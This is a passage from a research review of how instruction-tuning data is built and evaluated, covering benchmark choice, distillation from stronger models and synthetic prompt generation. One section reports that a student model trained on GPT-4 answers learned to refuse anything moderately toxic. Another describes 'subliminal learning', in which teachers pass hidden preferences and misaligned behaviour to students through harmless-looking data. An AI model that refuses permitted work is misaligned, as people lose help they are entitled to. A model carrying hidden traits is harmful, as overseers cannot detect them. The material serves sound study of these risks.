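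This is direct evidence that researchers' instructions can rank models as real prompts do, but it is an easy case. The systems ranged from an untuned 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4, and almost any sensible prompts would put those two in the right order. The researchers had also used the demo's prompts as a guide when assembling the set, so some agreement was built in. They describe the prompts, including the real ones, as relatively simple and single-turn. The benchmark's developers similarly warn on tatsu-lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* that the set contains mainly simple instructions.

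### Tests built from real prompts

By 2024, researchers had large public collections of real prompts. One came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter any prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Another was WildChat, a set of one million conversations between users and chatbots.

Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) selected 1,024 tasks from WildChat for *WildBench*, dropping those that several models all rated easy but roughly keeping the original mix of categories. Comparing these tasks with AlpacaEval shows what the researchers' instructions had missed. More than half of AlpacaEval is information seeking, 6% is coding and 3% is maths. Over 20 of its prompts are requests for recipes. Its prompts average 165 characters, compared with 979 in WildBench.

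The choice of benchmark can change which model ranks higher. On AlpacaEval, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored higher than the 70-billion-parameter one, 44.7% to 34.4%. On WildBench the larger model led, 60.4 to 53.9. The smaller model had kept up with the larger one on information-seeking and creative tasks, which are common in AlpacaEval. Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal to AlpacaEval's selection of tasks and to weaknesses in how it instructs its judge.

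Real prompts make a better test when they are filtered for quality, however. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-4-Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and the researchers kept 500 that had at least six of them. When they applied the same method to WildChat, the model rankings from 250 filtered prompts had a Spearman correlation of 0.915 with the rankings from Chatbot Arena's voters (1 means the same order), compared with 0.455 for 250 random WildChat prompts.

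Sampling noise doesn't fully explain this, because the random prompts still separated three quarters of the model pairs with confidence, but often in a different order from the voters' ranking. Perhaps both answers to an easy prompt are usually fine, so the winner depends on the judge's taste in style. Filtering also skews the mix of tasks. By WildBench's count, over 57% of Arena-Hard is coding and debugging, so it represents what people ask no better than AlpacaEval does.

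These benchmarks also use different judges and scoring rules. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the prompts by having the same judges score the same 18 models on both sets. With GPT-4o choosing between pairs of answers, the correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.944 for Arena-Hard's prompts and 0.884 for AlpacaEval's. They write that Arena-Hard's prompts always did better, but their results include exceptions. For instance, when Llama 3.1 70B scored answers one at a time, AlpacaEval's prompts had the higher correlation, 0.884 to 0.721, under one way of combining the scores.

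Tests built from real prompts have not done better in every comparison. In *Auto-Arena* (2024), a test compiled without human effort reached a correlation of 0.917 with Chatbot Arena on nine models, higher than Arena-Hard. Part of that came from having models debate each other and a committee of models discuss the verdict, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) repeated the comparison between AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with 23 newer models. The table shows Spearman correlations with Chatbot Arena, using AlpacaEval's length-controlled score except in the row for Gao and colleagues' experiment.

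| Study | Models | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 20 | 0.919 | 0.932 |
| Lin and colleagues | 14 | 0.924 | 0.965 |
| *Auto-Arena* | 9 | 0.821 | 0.857 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4o as judge | 18 | 0.884 | 0.944 |
| *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* | 23 | 0.746 | 0.905 |

Arena-Hard is ahead in every row, but its prompts come from the site that supplies the reference ranking, which probably helps it. Its lead was small in 2024 and is widest with the newest models. The 2025 paper suggests that stronger models are harder to rank. AlpacaEval's simple prompts may no longer be difficult enough to tell them apart.

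All of these correlations make the benchmarks look more useful for comparing datasets than they are. Tuning the same base model on two versions of a dataset usually produces models of similar quality. Gao and colleagues found that agreement with Chatbot Arena dropped sharply for pairs of models of similar quality, whichever prompts they used. On AlpacaEval's prompts with GPT-4o as judge, it fell by 25 points when they counted only pairs within about 40 rating points of each other. A benchmark that reliably ranks GPT-4 above a 7-billion-parameter model may therefore be unable to show which of two instruction sets is better.

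Work from 2026 on narrower systems gives mixed results. Kucia (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, tested a university faculty's document-search system with 1,851 synthetic questions and 322 that students had supplied in a survey. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the synthetic ones 15.7. The students concentrated on a few administrative topics and asked about things the synthetic questions didn't cover. Configurations that did very well on the synthetic questions did much worse on the students', and tuning on synthetic questions led to a slower search method. In *AgentSearchBench* (2026), which tests methods of searching for a suitable AI agent, the methods ranked in the same order on synthetic and realistic requests but scored lower on the realistic ones. Synthetic tests may therefore be adequate for choosing between methods even when they overstate how well the chosen one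 will work.

Even a perfect sample of real prompts goes out of date, because people adjust what they ask to what a model can do. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) formalizes this. A fixed benchmark gives every model the same prompts, but in a live trial the prompts depend on both the model and its users, so two models may face different requests. Lin and colleagues attribute the length of WildChat's prompts partly to one of the models behind it, which could accept very long inputs. OpenAI's customers in 2021 had no reason to paste in a whole report, so a test built from their prompts would not have included one.

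## Choosing the model that writes the answers

Rewriting Self-Instruct's outputs with text-davinci-003, without changing the instructions, raised the share of A grades on the user-oriented instructions by 10 points. Many later datasets take all their answers from a stronger model. In chat tests, changing the answering model has moved scores by as much as 41 points. But much of that gain is in style, and the trained model picks up less of the stronger model's knowledge than the scores suggest.

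### Alpaca

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that a Stanford group built in the style of Self-Instruct for under $600. The group prompted text-davinci-003 with Self-Instruct's 175 seed tasks as examples and had it write new tasks and answer them. This produced 52,000 instructions with outputs for less than $500. The group simplified Self-Instruct's process, for instance by using one example per instruction instead of an average of 1.6, but the announcement leaves most details to the project's code. Training LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, on the data took three hours and cost less than $100 in computing.

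Alpaca's switch to text-davinci-003 turned self-training into distillation. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 learned from its own text, so it could only get better at using abilities it already had. In Alpaca, LLaMA learned from the output of a model that OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Alpaca therefore shows that copying a tuned model's behavior is cheap, but like Unnatural Instructions, it is poor evidence that a developer can do without human data.

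Five of Alpaca's student authors compared its answers with text-davinci-003's on the Self-Instruct evaluation set, without knowing which model wrote which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, with a margin of error of about 7 points on its share of wins. Other evaluations were less favorable to models like Alpaca. Crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm preferred text-davinci-003's answers more often than those of a model similar to Alpaca. In the study described next, where GPT-4 was the judge, LLaMA 7B trained on Alpaca's data won only 21.4% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003.

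Taori and colleagues also limited Alpaca to academic use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' outputs to develop competing models. It helps to read a commercial model's terms before generating data to distill it.

### One base model trained on twelve datasets

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA separately on 12 public datasets. They used the same chat format for every dataset and trained all the model's parameters for two epochs. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers with text-davinci-003's on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. These are the results for the datasets most relevant here.

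| Dataset | Source of prompts | Source of answers | Examples | Average answer, tokens | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super-NaturalInstructions | Research tasks | Existing datasets | 96,913 | 39 | 4.2% |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | 82,439 | 29 | 5.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-002 | 68,478 | 24 | 8.4% |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 65 | 21.9% |
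| Baize | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 210,311 | 53 | 21.9% |
| Open Assistant | Crowdsourced writers | Crowdsourced writers | 34,795 | 213 | 58.1% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 162 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | Real users | Various chatbots | 168,864 | 358 | 70.5% |

GPT4-Alpaca pairs Alpaca's instructions with new answers from GPT-4, so comparing it with Alpaca isolates the effect of the answers. Replacing the answers raised the win rate by 41.2 points. The win rate was another 7.4 points higher with ShareGPT, a set of conversations that people had with chatbots and chose to share. With 805 test instructions, the margin of error for such a difference is about 5 points, so the 7.4-point gain is probably not just sampling noise.

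The 7.4 points don't isolate the effect of real user prompts, because moving from GPT4-Alpaca to ShareGPT also changes the answering models and replaces single exchanges with conversations averaging 3.2 turns. ShareGPT also has over three times as many examples, and its answers are more than twice as long. Real prompts might add more than 7.4 points if ShareGPT's answers are worse than GPT-4's, or nothing if the longer answers explain the whole gain.

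The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA showed the same pattern. New answers to Alpaca's instructions added 35.9 points, and moving to ShareGPT added 5.1.

### Answer length and the judge

The 41.2 points probably overstate how much better GPT-4's answers were, because GPT-4 was also the judge and may rate answers that resemble its own more highly. It also seems to give long answers higher ratings. Across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rate had a 0.96 correlation with the average number of unique tokens in a model's answers. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 was just counting tokens, and longer answers are often more useful. But with a correlation this high, qualities unrelated to length can explain little of the difference in win rate between these models.

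Baize's answers came from ChatGPT, which itself beat text-davinci-003 83.6% of the time on AlpacaEval, but they were short, and Baize did no better than Alpaca. Open Assistant's answers came from people, not from a stronger model, and it reached 58.1% with the fewest examples in the table. Familiarity with the test may explain some of that score, since 188 of AlpacaEval's instructions came from the Open Assistant project.

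Human raters did not always agree with GPT-4. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Tülu model on a mixture of human-written and GPT-written data, and a 65-billion-parameter model on the human-written part alone. GPT-4 gave the smaller model the higher win rate, 48.6% to 43.4%. When 18 expert annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable, the larger model appeared to do better. A builder choosing between two answering models should therefore control for length and have people check a sample for errors.

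### What the academic benchmarks show

The same models also took tests with fixed answers. The last column is the plain average of the other five.

| Training data | General knowledge (MMLU) | Grade-school maths (GSM) | Hard reasoning (BIG-bench Hard) | Multilingual questions (TyDiQA) | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | 33.6 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 24.3 |
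| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 25.2 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 30.6 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 30.4 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 32.5 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 36.3 |

Here, GPT-4's answers raised Alpaca's average by only two points, while switching from GPT4-Alpaca to ShareGPT added almost four. On AlpacaEval, the first gain was the larger one. Most of the ShareGPT gain here came from maths, and again we can't tell whether the prompts, the answers or the amount of data produced it. GPT4-Alpaca still averaged slightly less than untuned LLaMA.

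The loss was largest on multilingual questions. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of what it knew because the training data contained little multilingual text. TyDiQA's scoring may also contribute, since its overlap score, like ROUGE-L, penalizes extra words.

Training on Self-Instruct's data made LLaMA 13B worse on all five tests, although the same data had improved GPT-3. LLaMA 13B was a newer model, so learning from GPT-3's mistakes did it more harm. The researchers likewise blame the quality of the outputs. Anyone reusing an old synthetic dataset should keep the instructions and have a current model answer them again.

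### Fifty models answering the same real prompts

A later study, *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025), held the prompts constant and varied the answering model much more widely. It had more than 50 open-weight models, ranging from 0.5 to 104 billion parameters, answer the user turns from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations behind WildBench. Each model took part in over a million conversations. The users' later messages stayed the same, so some may have referred to an answer that the new model never gave.

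For the main comparison, the researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 250,000 conversations from each of six answering models. They tested the trained models on nine benchmarks, four of which appear below. These AlpacaEval scores are adjusted for answer length and come from a different version and judge than those in the Tülu study, so the two sets of win rates aren't comparable.

| Answering model | AlpacaEval | Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Mixed questions (MixEval) | Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
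|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41.0 | 37 | 65 | 30 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini, 52B | 25.1 | 26 | 57 | 29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 | 34 | 65 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.1 | 38 | 65 | 33 |
| Qwen2 7B | 17.3 | 29 | 61 | 30 |
| Command R+, 104B | 13.4 | 28 | 60 | 32 |

The choice of answering model changed the AlpacaEval score by almost 28 points but the knowledge score by only four. Model size was a poor predictor of the results. The largest model's answers led to the weakest chat results, while the 8-billion-parameter Llama was the best source for two of the four tests and tied for best on a third.

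A high leaderboard rank was also a poor guide. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B were essentially tied on AlpacaEval, yet the models trained on their answers differed by 16 points. To find out why, Feuer and Hegde examined 80 answers from each of the two large models (the teachers) and the two models trained on their answers (the students). Qwen used bold text 741 times and its student 808 times, while Llama used it 406 times and its student 331. The students' other formatting was similarly close to their teachers'.

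The students copied their teachers' accuracy less well. The judge preferred the Qwen student's answers to the Llama student's, but it reversed its verdict on five prompts when the researchers replaced the Llama student's answer with one from Llama 3.3 70B. For four of the five, it cited the student's factual errors. Five cases are very few, but they suggest that training passed on the teacher's layout and thoroughness more readily than its factual accuracy.

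Length doesn't seem to explain Qwen's advantage. When the researchers cut Qwen's answers so that none was longer than Llama's, the student's average over nine benchmarks rose from 0.400 to 0.404.

Combining answers from two teachers brought no overall benefit either. A student trained on a mixture of Qwen and Llama answers scored 39.9 on AlpacaEval, slightly below the 41.7 of a student trained on the same number of Qwen conversations, though it beat both single-teacher students on MT-Bench, another chat test. Teachers from the student's own model family sometimes helped. The base version of Qwen2 7B averaged 0.43 after training on answers from the tuned Qwen2 7B and 0.39 after training on answers from Llama 3.1 8B. For a Llama student, the advantage of a same-family teacher was only 0.01, and the student got its best chat score after training on answers from Qwen2.5 72B.

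These results are a good reason to run a pilot before paying for a full set of answers. A builder can have several candidate models answer the same few thousand prompts, train a student on each set of answers, and compare the students. WildChat-50M provides less evidence about whether real prompts are necessary, because every student in its main comparison trained on real prompts.

### How much the prompts contribute to the habit of answering

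If the answering model matters so much, a base model may learn little from the prompts beyond the fact that it should answer. Hewitt and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B learned to follow instructions from answers alone. They also tried pairing instructions with answers from a single narrow domain. As before, the score is the win rate against the same model after ordinary instruction tuning.

| Training data | Win rate |
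|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| Grade-school maths | 23.7% |
| Poems written from titles | 22.9% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% |
| Chess games | 2.1% |

A model trained only on poems could write an ordinary recipe or biography when asked. It used the style of its training data mainly for requests that resembled that data. Training on chess games taught nothing useful, so the training data seems to need some resemblance to ordinary answers, but the training prompts did not need to cover the test requests.

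Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, kept the prompts varied but made them unreadable. Their program shuffles the words of an instruction, adds exclamation marks, then repeatedly changes one token at a time, keeping the changes that make it easiest for two language models to reconstruct the original. A maths problem about starfish became a string that begins "lEach and: algebra dinner! absolutely 7 do): shortly."

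The researchers garbled the instructions in LIMA, a set of about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and left the answers readable. GPT-4 first shortened the instructions because the originals were too long for the garbling program. The researchers trained three base models on the garbled version and compared each with the same model trained on the readable version. The win rates were 49.8% for Llama 3 8B, 47.1% for Gemma 2 9B and 52.2% for Llama 3 70B, where 50% means equal quality.

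The garbled instructions still carried their meaning, so this result is weaker evidence against prompts than it seems. Duan and colleagues also tested random tokens and empty instructions. On MixEval, Llama 3 70B scored 76.0 with readable instructions, 74.8 with garbled ones, 62.7 with random ones and 63.1 with empty ones. The smaller models lost less, between 2 and 8 points. So a model can learn to answer from training data without meaningful prompts, but it answers better if the training prompts match their answers.

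None of these experiments completely removes the influence of the prompts. LIMA's answers were written in response to prompts, so even a model trained on the answers alone sees the range of topics those prompts covered. But the results do show that a synthetic instruction need not read like something a user would type. Kung and Peng had reached a similar conclusion about task definitions, which they could shorten drastically with little loss in performance.

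### The case against imitating a stronger model

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that this kind of distillation mostly copies style. They trained GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers from ShareGPT, two Discord servers and a public set of questions. The results looked excellent at first, with crowdworkers rating about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

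More of this data brought the models closer to ChatGPT in every measure of style. When ChatGPT used a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the model tuned on the most data 81%, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But accuracy did not improve on any of the benchmarks, and it fell on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

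| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad collection of ChatGPT answers | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 synthetic factual questions with ChatGPT's answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues argue that a base model learns nearly everything it knows in pretraining and that tuning only teaches it how to present that knowledge. If the training answers contain facts the base model never learned, tuning may even teach it to guess. Crowdworkers missed the resulting errors because the answers were fluent and confident. The researchers concluded that open-source developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data.

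Most of the broad collection came from real users' conversations, so real prompts did not prevent the problem. The only data that improved factual accuracy were synthetic. ChatGPT had written the 6,000 questions in the style of the test, starting from a seed set of ten. For a specific task, generated prompts that match it can be more useful than a much larger sample of real user prompts.

Wang and colleagues replied that results differed too much between datasets for imitation to affect only style, and that varied data covering many skills could bring large improvements. In their Tülu study, training on ShareGPT raised LLaMA 13B's MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3. When the prompt includes five solved questions, as in Gudibande and colleagues' test, the score rises only from 46.4 to 47.7, so most of the seven-point gain came from learning the format. The gain in maths is harder to dismiss, because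 the score rose from 14.5 to 27.0 with eight solved problems in the prompt both before and after training. Gudibande and colleagues also report a learning rate 100 times higher than the Tülu study's, which could have made their models forget more.

Later work supports part of each position. Feuer and Hegde found that student models inherit clarity, tone and thoroughness even from general conversations, but inherit knowledge and mathematical skill only from data chosen for that purpose. They also point out that distillation has become a powerful way to build reasoning models, so imitation can transfer more than style when the training answers demonstrate the skill. The critique applies best to short answers to general requests, the kind of data Alpaca made popular. Even for such data, Gudibande and colleagues thought imitation was a good substitute for paid annotation if the base model was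 already strong.

### Errors and traits that pass to the student

A student model learns its teacher's mistakes as if they were correct answers, and it also learns the teacher's way of refusing. The Tülu study measured how often 13-billion-parameter models produced hateful text when given prompts designed to elicit it. The rate was 58.1% after training on Alpaca and 1.2% after training on GPT4-Alpaca, which has the same instructions with GPT-4's answers. GPT-4's own rate was 10.6%. The researchers suspect that the student learned to refuse anything moderately toxic, without GPT-4's balance between caution and helpfulness. Developers can find habits like this by reading the training answers.

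A teacher model can pass on traits that aren't visible in its answers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a teacher model that liked owls write sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behavior also passed through seemingly harmless data. Filtering by content can't prevent this, because the numbers contain nothing about owls to remove. According to Cloud and colleagues, the effect occurs only if the teacher and student share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this condition. It tested three animal preferences and found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

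The signal seems to be concentrated in a few token positions. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work on "divergence tokens", the rare positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. Leaving these positions out of training removes most of the effect.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, dispute how much the effect matters in practice. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In their experiments with open-weight models, the preference transferred most strongly with an intermediate number of added weights, and did not transfer when they trained all of the model's weights. Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing text placed before a user's request. Before training, Qwen2.5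 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one.

Calling the effect an artifact may be too dismissive, because many developers use LoRA and keep the same system prompt from training to deployment, and with one such prompt the rate reached 97.9%. Nief and colleagues also could not examine the OpenAI models in which the original researchers had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. But the evidence mostly concerns simple traits. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in 2026, favorite animals and trees may not be a good guide to how complex traits spread.

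Alpaca was at little risk from this channel, since text-davinci-003 and LLaMA have different base models. The risk is higher when a base model is trained on answers from a tuned version of itself, the same arrangement that gave Feuer and Hegde's Qwen student its advantage. A builder who chooses this arrangement should test the teacher for unwanted traits before generating data. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), the strength of the teacher's preference explained 73.8% of the variation in how students ranked for the same preference. The test should also cover related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop a preference similar but not identical to the teacher's.

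## Making generated prompts more varied and more difficult

Using a stronger model to write the answers can't make up for requests that are missing from the training set. A model that writes thousands of instructions keeps producing the most probable tasks, and Self-Instruct's filter compares wording, so it misses repeated tasks that are phrased differently. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that 100,000 examples generated by running Self-Instruct with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a tuned model from Meta, mostly followed patterns set by the seed tasks.

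Most methods for making prompts more varied or more difficult give the generator new material each time, such as an existing instruction to make harder, a web page, a description of a person or a real user's request. Magpie, by contrast, gives it almost nothing. Several of these methods also use data from real users at some stage.

### Rewriting instructions to make them harder

*WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which ChatGPT rewrites existing instructions over several rounds. In each round, a program picks one of six operations at random for each instruction. Five make the instruction harder: adding a constraint, asking about the subject in more depth, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or adding input such as code or a data table. The sixth creates a new, "even more rare" instruction in the same domain. The paper's example starts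 from "1+1=?". A first rewrite might ask for the sum in binary, and a second for an explanation of each step. Most of the rewriting prompts allow only 10 to 20 extra words, because the researchers expected the model to generalize worse if the set was full of extremely complex instructions.

The program rejects a rewrite that ChatGPT judges equivalent to the original prompt or that copies phrases such as "rewritten prompt". It also rejects a rewrite if ChatGPT's answer has fewer than 80 words and contains "sorry", so the set can't get much harder than ChatGPT can handle. After any rejection, the original prompt goes back into the pool for the next round.

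Four rounds of Evol-Instruct expanded Alpaca's 52,000 instructions to 250,000, with answers from ChatGPT. To compare them with real prompts, the researchers trained LLaMA 7B on 70,000 of them and tested it against Vicuna, a LLaMA 7B trained on 70,000 ShareGPT conversations. Human annotators gave the new model a win rate 12.4 points higher than Vicuna's on 218 instructions that the researchers had collected to cover every level of difficulty. On Vicuna's 80 test prompts, the lead was 3.8 points, or three prompts, and GPT-4 rated the two models about equal. Evol-Instruct's advantage over real prompts therefore appeared mainly on the first test, which had an unusually large share of hard instructions. When Xu and colleagues later trained Llama 3 8B on each kind of data, the ShareGPT model scored 9.7 on AlpacaEval and the Evol-Instruct model scored 8.5, a difference within the margin of error.

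On the hardest instructions, annotators preferred the new model's answers to ChatGPT's, 42.9% to 35.0%, but ChatGPT's answers did better when GPT-4 was the judge. Because ChatGPT had written all the training answers, the annotators' preference is more likely to reflect presentation than better problem-solving. The researchers also cite people's preference for tidy formatting.

The method makes prompts harder more readily than it introduces new subjects. Only one operation in six starts a new task, and it stays within the same domain, so a starting set with no legal questions will probably produce few. Alpaca's instructions contain no users' requests, but the examples that show ChatGPT how to add input read like posts from a programming forum, and one ends by asking whether anyone can give a hint. A little of real people's phrasing seems to have entered through these examples.

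### Writing instructions for existing human text

The web covers far more subjects than any set of seed tasks, and some of its text would make good answers to instructions that nobody has written. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used a model to write those instructions. They trained LLaMA on 3,200 human-written examples from Open Assistant to predict the instruction from the answer, then gave it 502,000 passages from web pages, each taken from under a heading. Given a passage about removing rust from a bicycle chain, such a model might write "How do I clean a rusty bike chain?", and the passage would become the training output.

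Many passages make poor answers, so a second model, trained on the same 3,200 examples to write answers from prompts, rated each pair on a five-point scale. The researchers trained on the best pairs and had the improved model rate all the pairs again. They finally kept 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the passages. Without this selection, adding more pairs didn't improve the model.

The largest LLaMA trained this way, with 65 billion parameters, beat text-davinci-003 on 83.7% of AlpacaEval's instructions. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, did so on 71.8%. Both models were trained on data from Open Assistant, one of AlpacaEval's sources, so familiarity with the test probably doesn't explain the gap. Distillation doesn't explain it either, because no stronger model wrote or selected the training data. The 33-billion-parameter version improved from 49.5 to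 55.4 on the general knowledge test MMLU but fell from 58.6 to 46.4 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

This method gets its variety from what people publish on the web. It uses no real user prompts, since Open Assistant's volunteers wrote their requests for a data-collection project. Its weakness is that people publish different things from what they ask a chatbot for. The web has many recipes and press releases but few corrected cover letters, so the method will probably produce few requests to work on the user's own text.

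### Inventing someone who asks

A program can also vary the generated prompts by inserting a persona, a short description of the person asking, into the generator's own prompt. When asked for a maths problem, the generator might write about drug doses if the persona is a nurse and about roof angles if it is a carpenter.

Persona Hub, from Tencent AI Lab, is a large collection of such descriptions. According to *Polypersona* (2025), it has a billion personas drawn from web data, and its developers have used them to generate maths problems, logic puzzles, instructions and other text. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) reports that the project showed personas can diversify synthetic training data, and that its public release contains 200,000 personas.

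A long list of personas can widen the range of subjects, but it is not a sample of a product's users, so it doesn't show how often each kind of person asks for something. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes reliable persona profiles for a target population as an unsolved problem, because the available real-world data are too fragmented to reconstruct whole people. The generator also still determines what a nurse persona asks about. The process uses no data from users unless the builder compiles the list from customer records.

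In *From REAL to SYNTHETIC*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) based each invented user on a web document and used real prompts as a guide. They collected 1.92 million conversations from seven datasets, including WildChat and ShareGPT, and removed near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored the remaining prompts for the seven qualities used in Arena-Hard, and the researchers kept the 29,000 with full marks as examples. For each example, they found a related web page and had the model invent a user and a reason for asking.

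They then reversed the process. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a new web document, along with the worked examples as a guide, and it generated a user with a motive and that user's request. For an abstract about genetic tests on thyroid samples, it generated a medical researcher who was developing a diagnostic tool. The request was for help designing a test that detects several mutations at once and overcomes the high false-negative rate of current methods. This request is specific and difficult, but more complete than what most people would type into a chat window.

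The finished set, SynthQuestions, has a million instructions. Llama 3 8B scored 18.9 on AlpacaEval after training on it, more than with any other open dataset in the paper's main table. That table leaves out Magpie, though the same base model had scored 25.1 after training on Magpie's best version. It also lists OpenHermes 2.5 at 9.9, but Xu and colleagues reported that score for the first OpenHermes and 12.9 for version 2.5.

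An experiment with 100,000 instructions gives better evidence for the method itself.

| How the model wrote the instructions | AlpacaEval | Grade-school maths |
|---|---|---|
| From documents, users and motives | 15.6 | 58.3 |
| The same, without maths and coding documents | 15.5 | 50.3 |
| From similar real prompts only | 10.9 | 45.3 |
| From random real prompts only | 10.6 | 43.8 |

The instructions in the last two rows came from the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so a weaker generator did better when it had documents to work from. Removing the maths and coding documents probably accounts for more than half of the loss in maths. Zhu and colleagues removed the documents, users and motives together, so we can't tell how much the invented user adds to the document. SynthQuestions openly uses real users' data, since real prompts served as examples throughout.

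### Reasoning about real prompts before writing new ones

*CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) kept the basic plan of Self-Instruct but had the generator reason before writing each prompt. For open-ended requests, the generator receives two real prompts, lists what they have in common, plans a similar prompt and then writes it. Given requests for a bakery slogan and a candle description, it might identify both as short advertisements for small businesses and write a request for an email about a pottery studio's spring sale. The two real prompts are drawn from the same category, out of eight, because mixing categories such as storytelling and coding could produce unnatural requests.

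The 4,000 seeds were selected from 20,000 WildChat prompts. For each of 5,000 pairs, the generator wrote 32 candidates. A reward model scored several answers to each candidate, and the researchers kept the candidate whose worst answer scored highest. They compared candidates only within a pair because a single cutoff for the whole set would have changed the mix of topics. The rule may still favor easier prompts, since hard prompts are most likely to get a bad answer.

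Llama 3.1 8B Instruct itself answered each prompt in every set 64 times, and a reward model chose a better and a worse answer for direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better one. Training on the generated prompts gave higher scores on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard than training on WildChat prompts, whether or not the researchers filtered either set. Because the same model answered all the prompts, better answers from a stronger teacher can't explain this result. But every generated prompt was derived from two real ones, so the result shows that expanding a few thousand real prompts can make them more useful for training, not that generated prompts can fully replace them.

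For maths and science, the seeds were 893 difficult problems with answers that a program can check. The generator wrote a new problem and solved it in the same response. It then solved the problem several more times from scratch, and the researchers kept the problem only if the most common answer matched the first one. Yu and colleagues report better results on four reasoning tests with this data than with two existing collections, s1k and OpenMathReasoning. The check removes many wrong answers, but it also removes valid problems that the generator can't solve reliably, which limits how hard the set can become.

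### Letting a tuned model write the user's turn

Magpie uses a chat model to generate prompts without seeds, documents or personas. A chat model receives conversations with markers that show where each user and assistant turn begins and ends. Magpie supplies only the marker that opens the user's turn. The most likely continuation is a request, so the model writes one and marks its end. A program then sends the request back in the usual format, and the model answers it. Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote a request for ideas for a partner's birthday in one case, and a rambling observation that coffee is lighter near the surface in another.

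On four GPUs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama wrote 3 million requests in about an hour and a half, while answering them took 50 hours. A system prompt that describes a maths tutor or a Japanese-speaking assistant steers the requests toward that subject or language, but a general-purpose system prompt made them easier and lowered their quality.

The variety has to come from the model's own training. Many developers compute the loss only on answers, so their models aren't trained to write requests, yet Magpie works on such models too. Xu and colleagues suspect that the models implicitly memorize what requests look like. If so, Magpie recovers part of the distribution of requests in Meta's tuning data, which contained more than 10 million examples. Meta has not released these data, so outsiders can't tell how many of the requests came from users. Magpie's results are therefore no better than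 those of Unnatural Instructions as evidence that real prompts are unnecessary.

The paper's comparisons with real prompts may be less decisive than they first appear. Each row shows AlpacaEval scores, adjusted for answer length, for Llama 3 8B after supervised training on one dataset.

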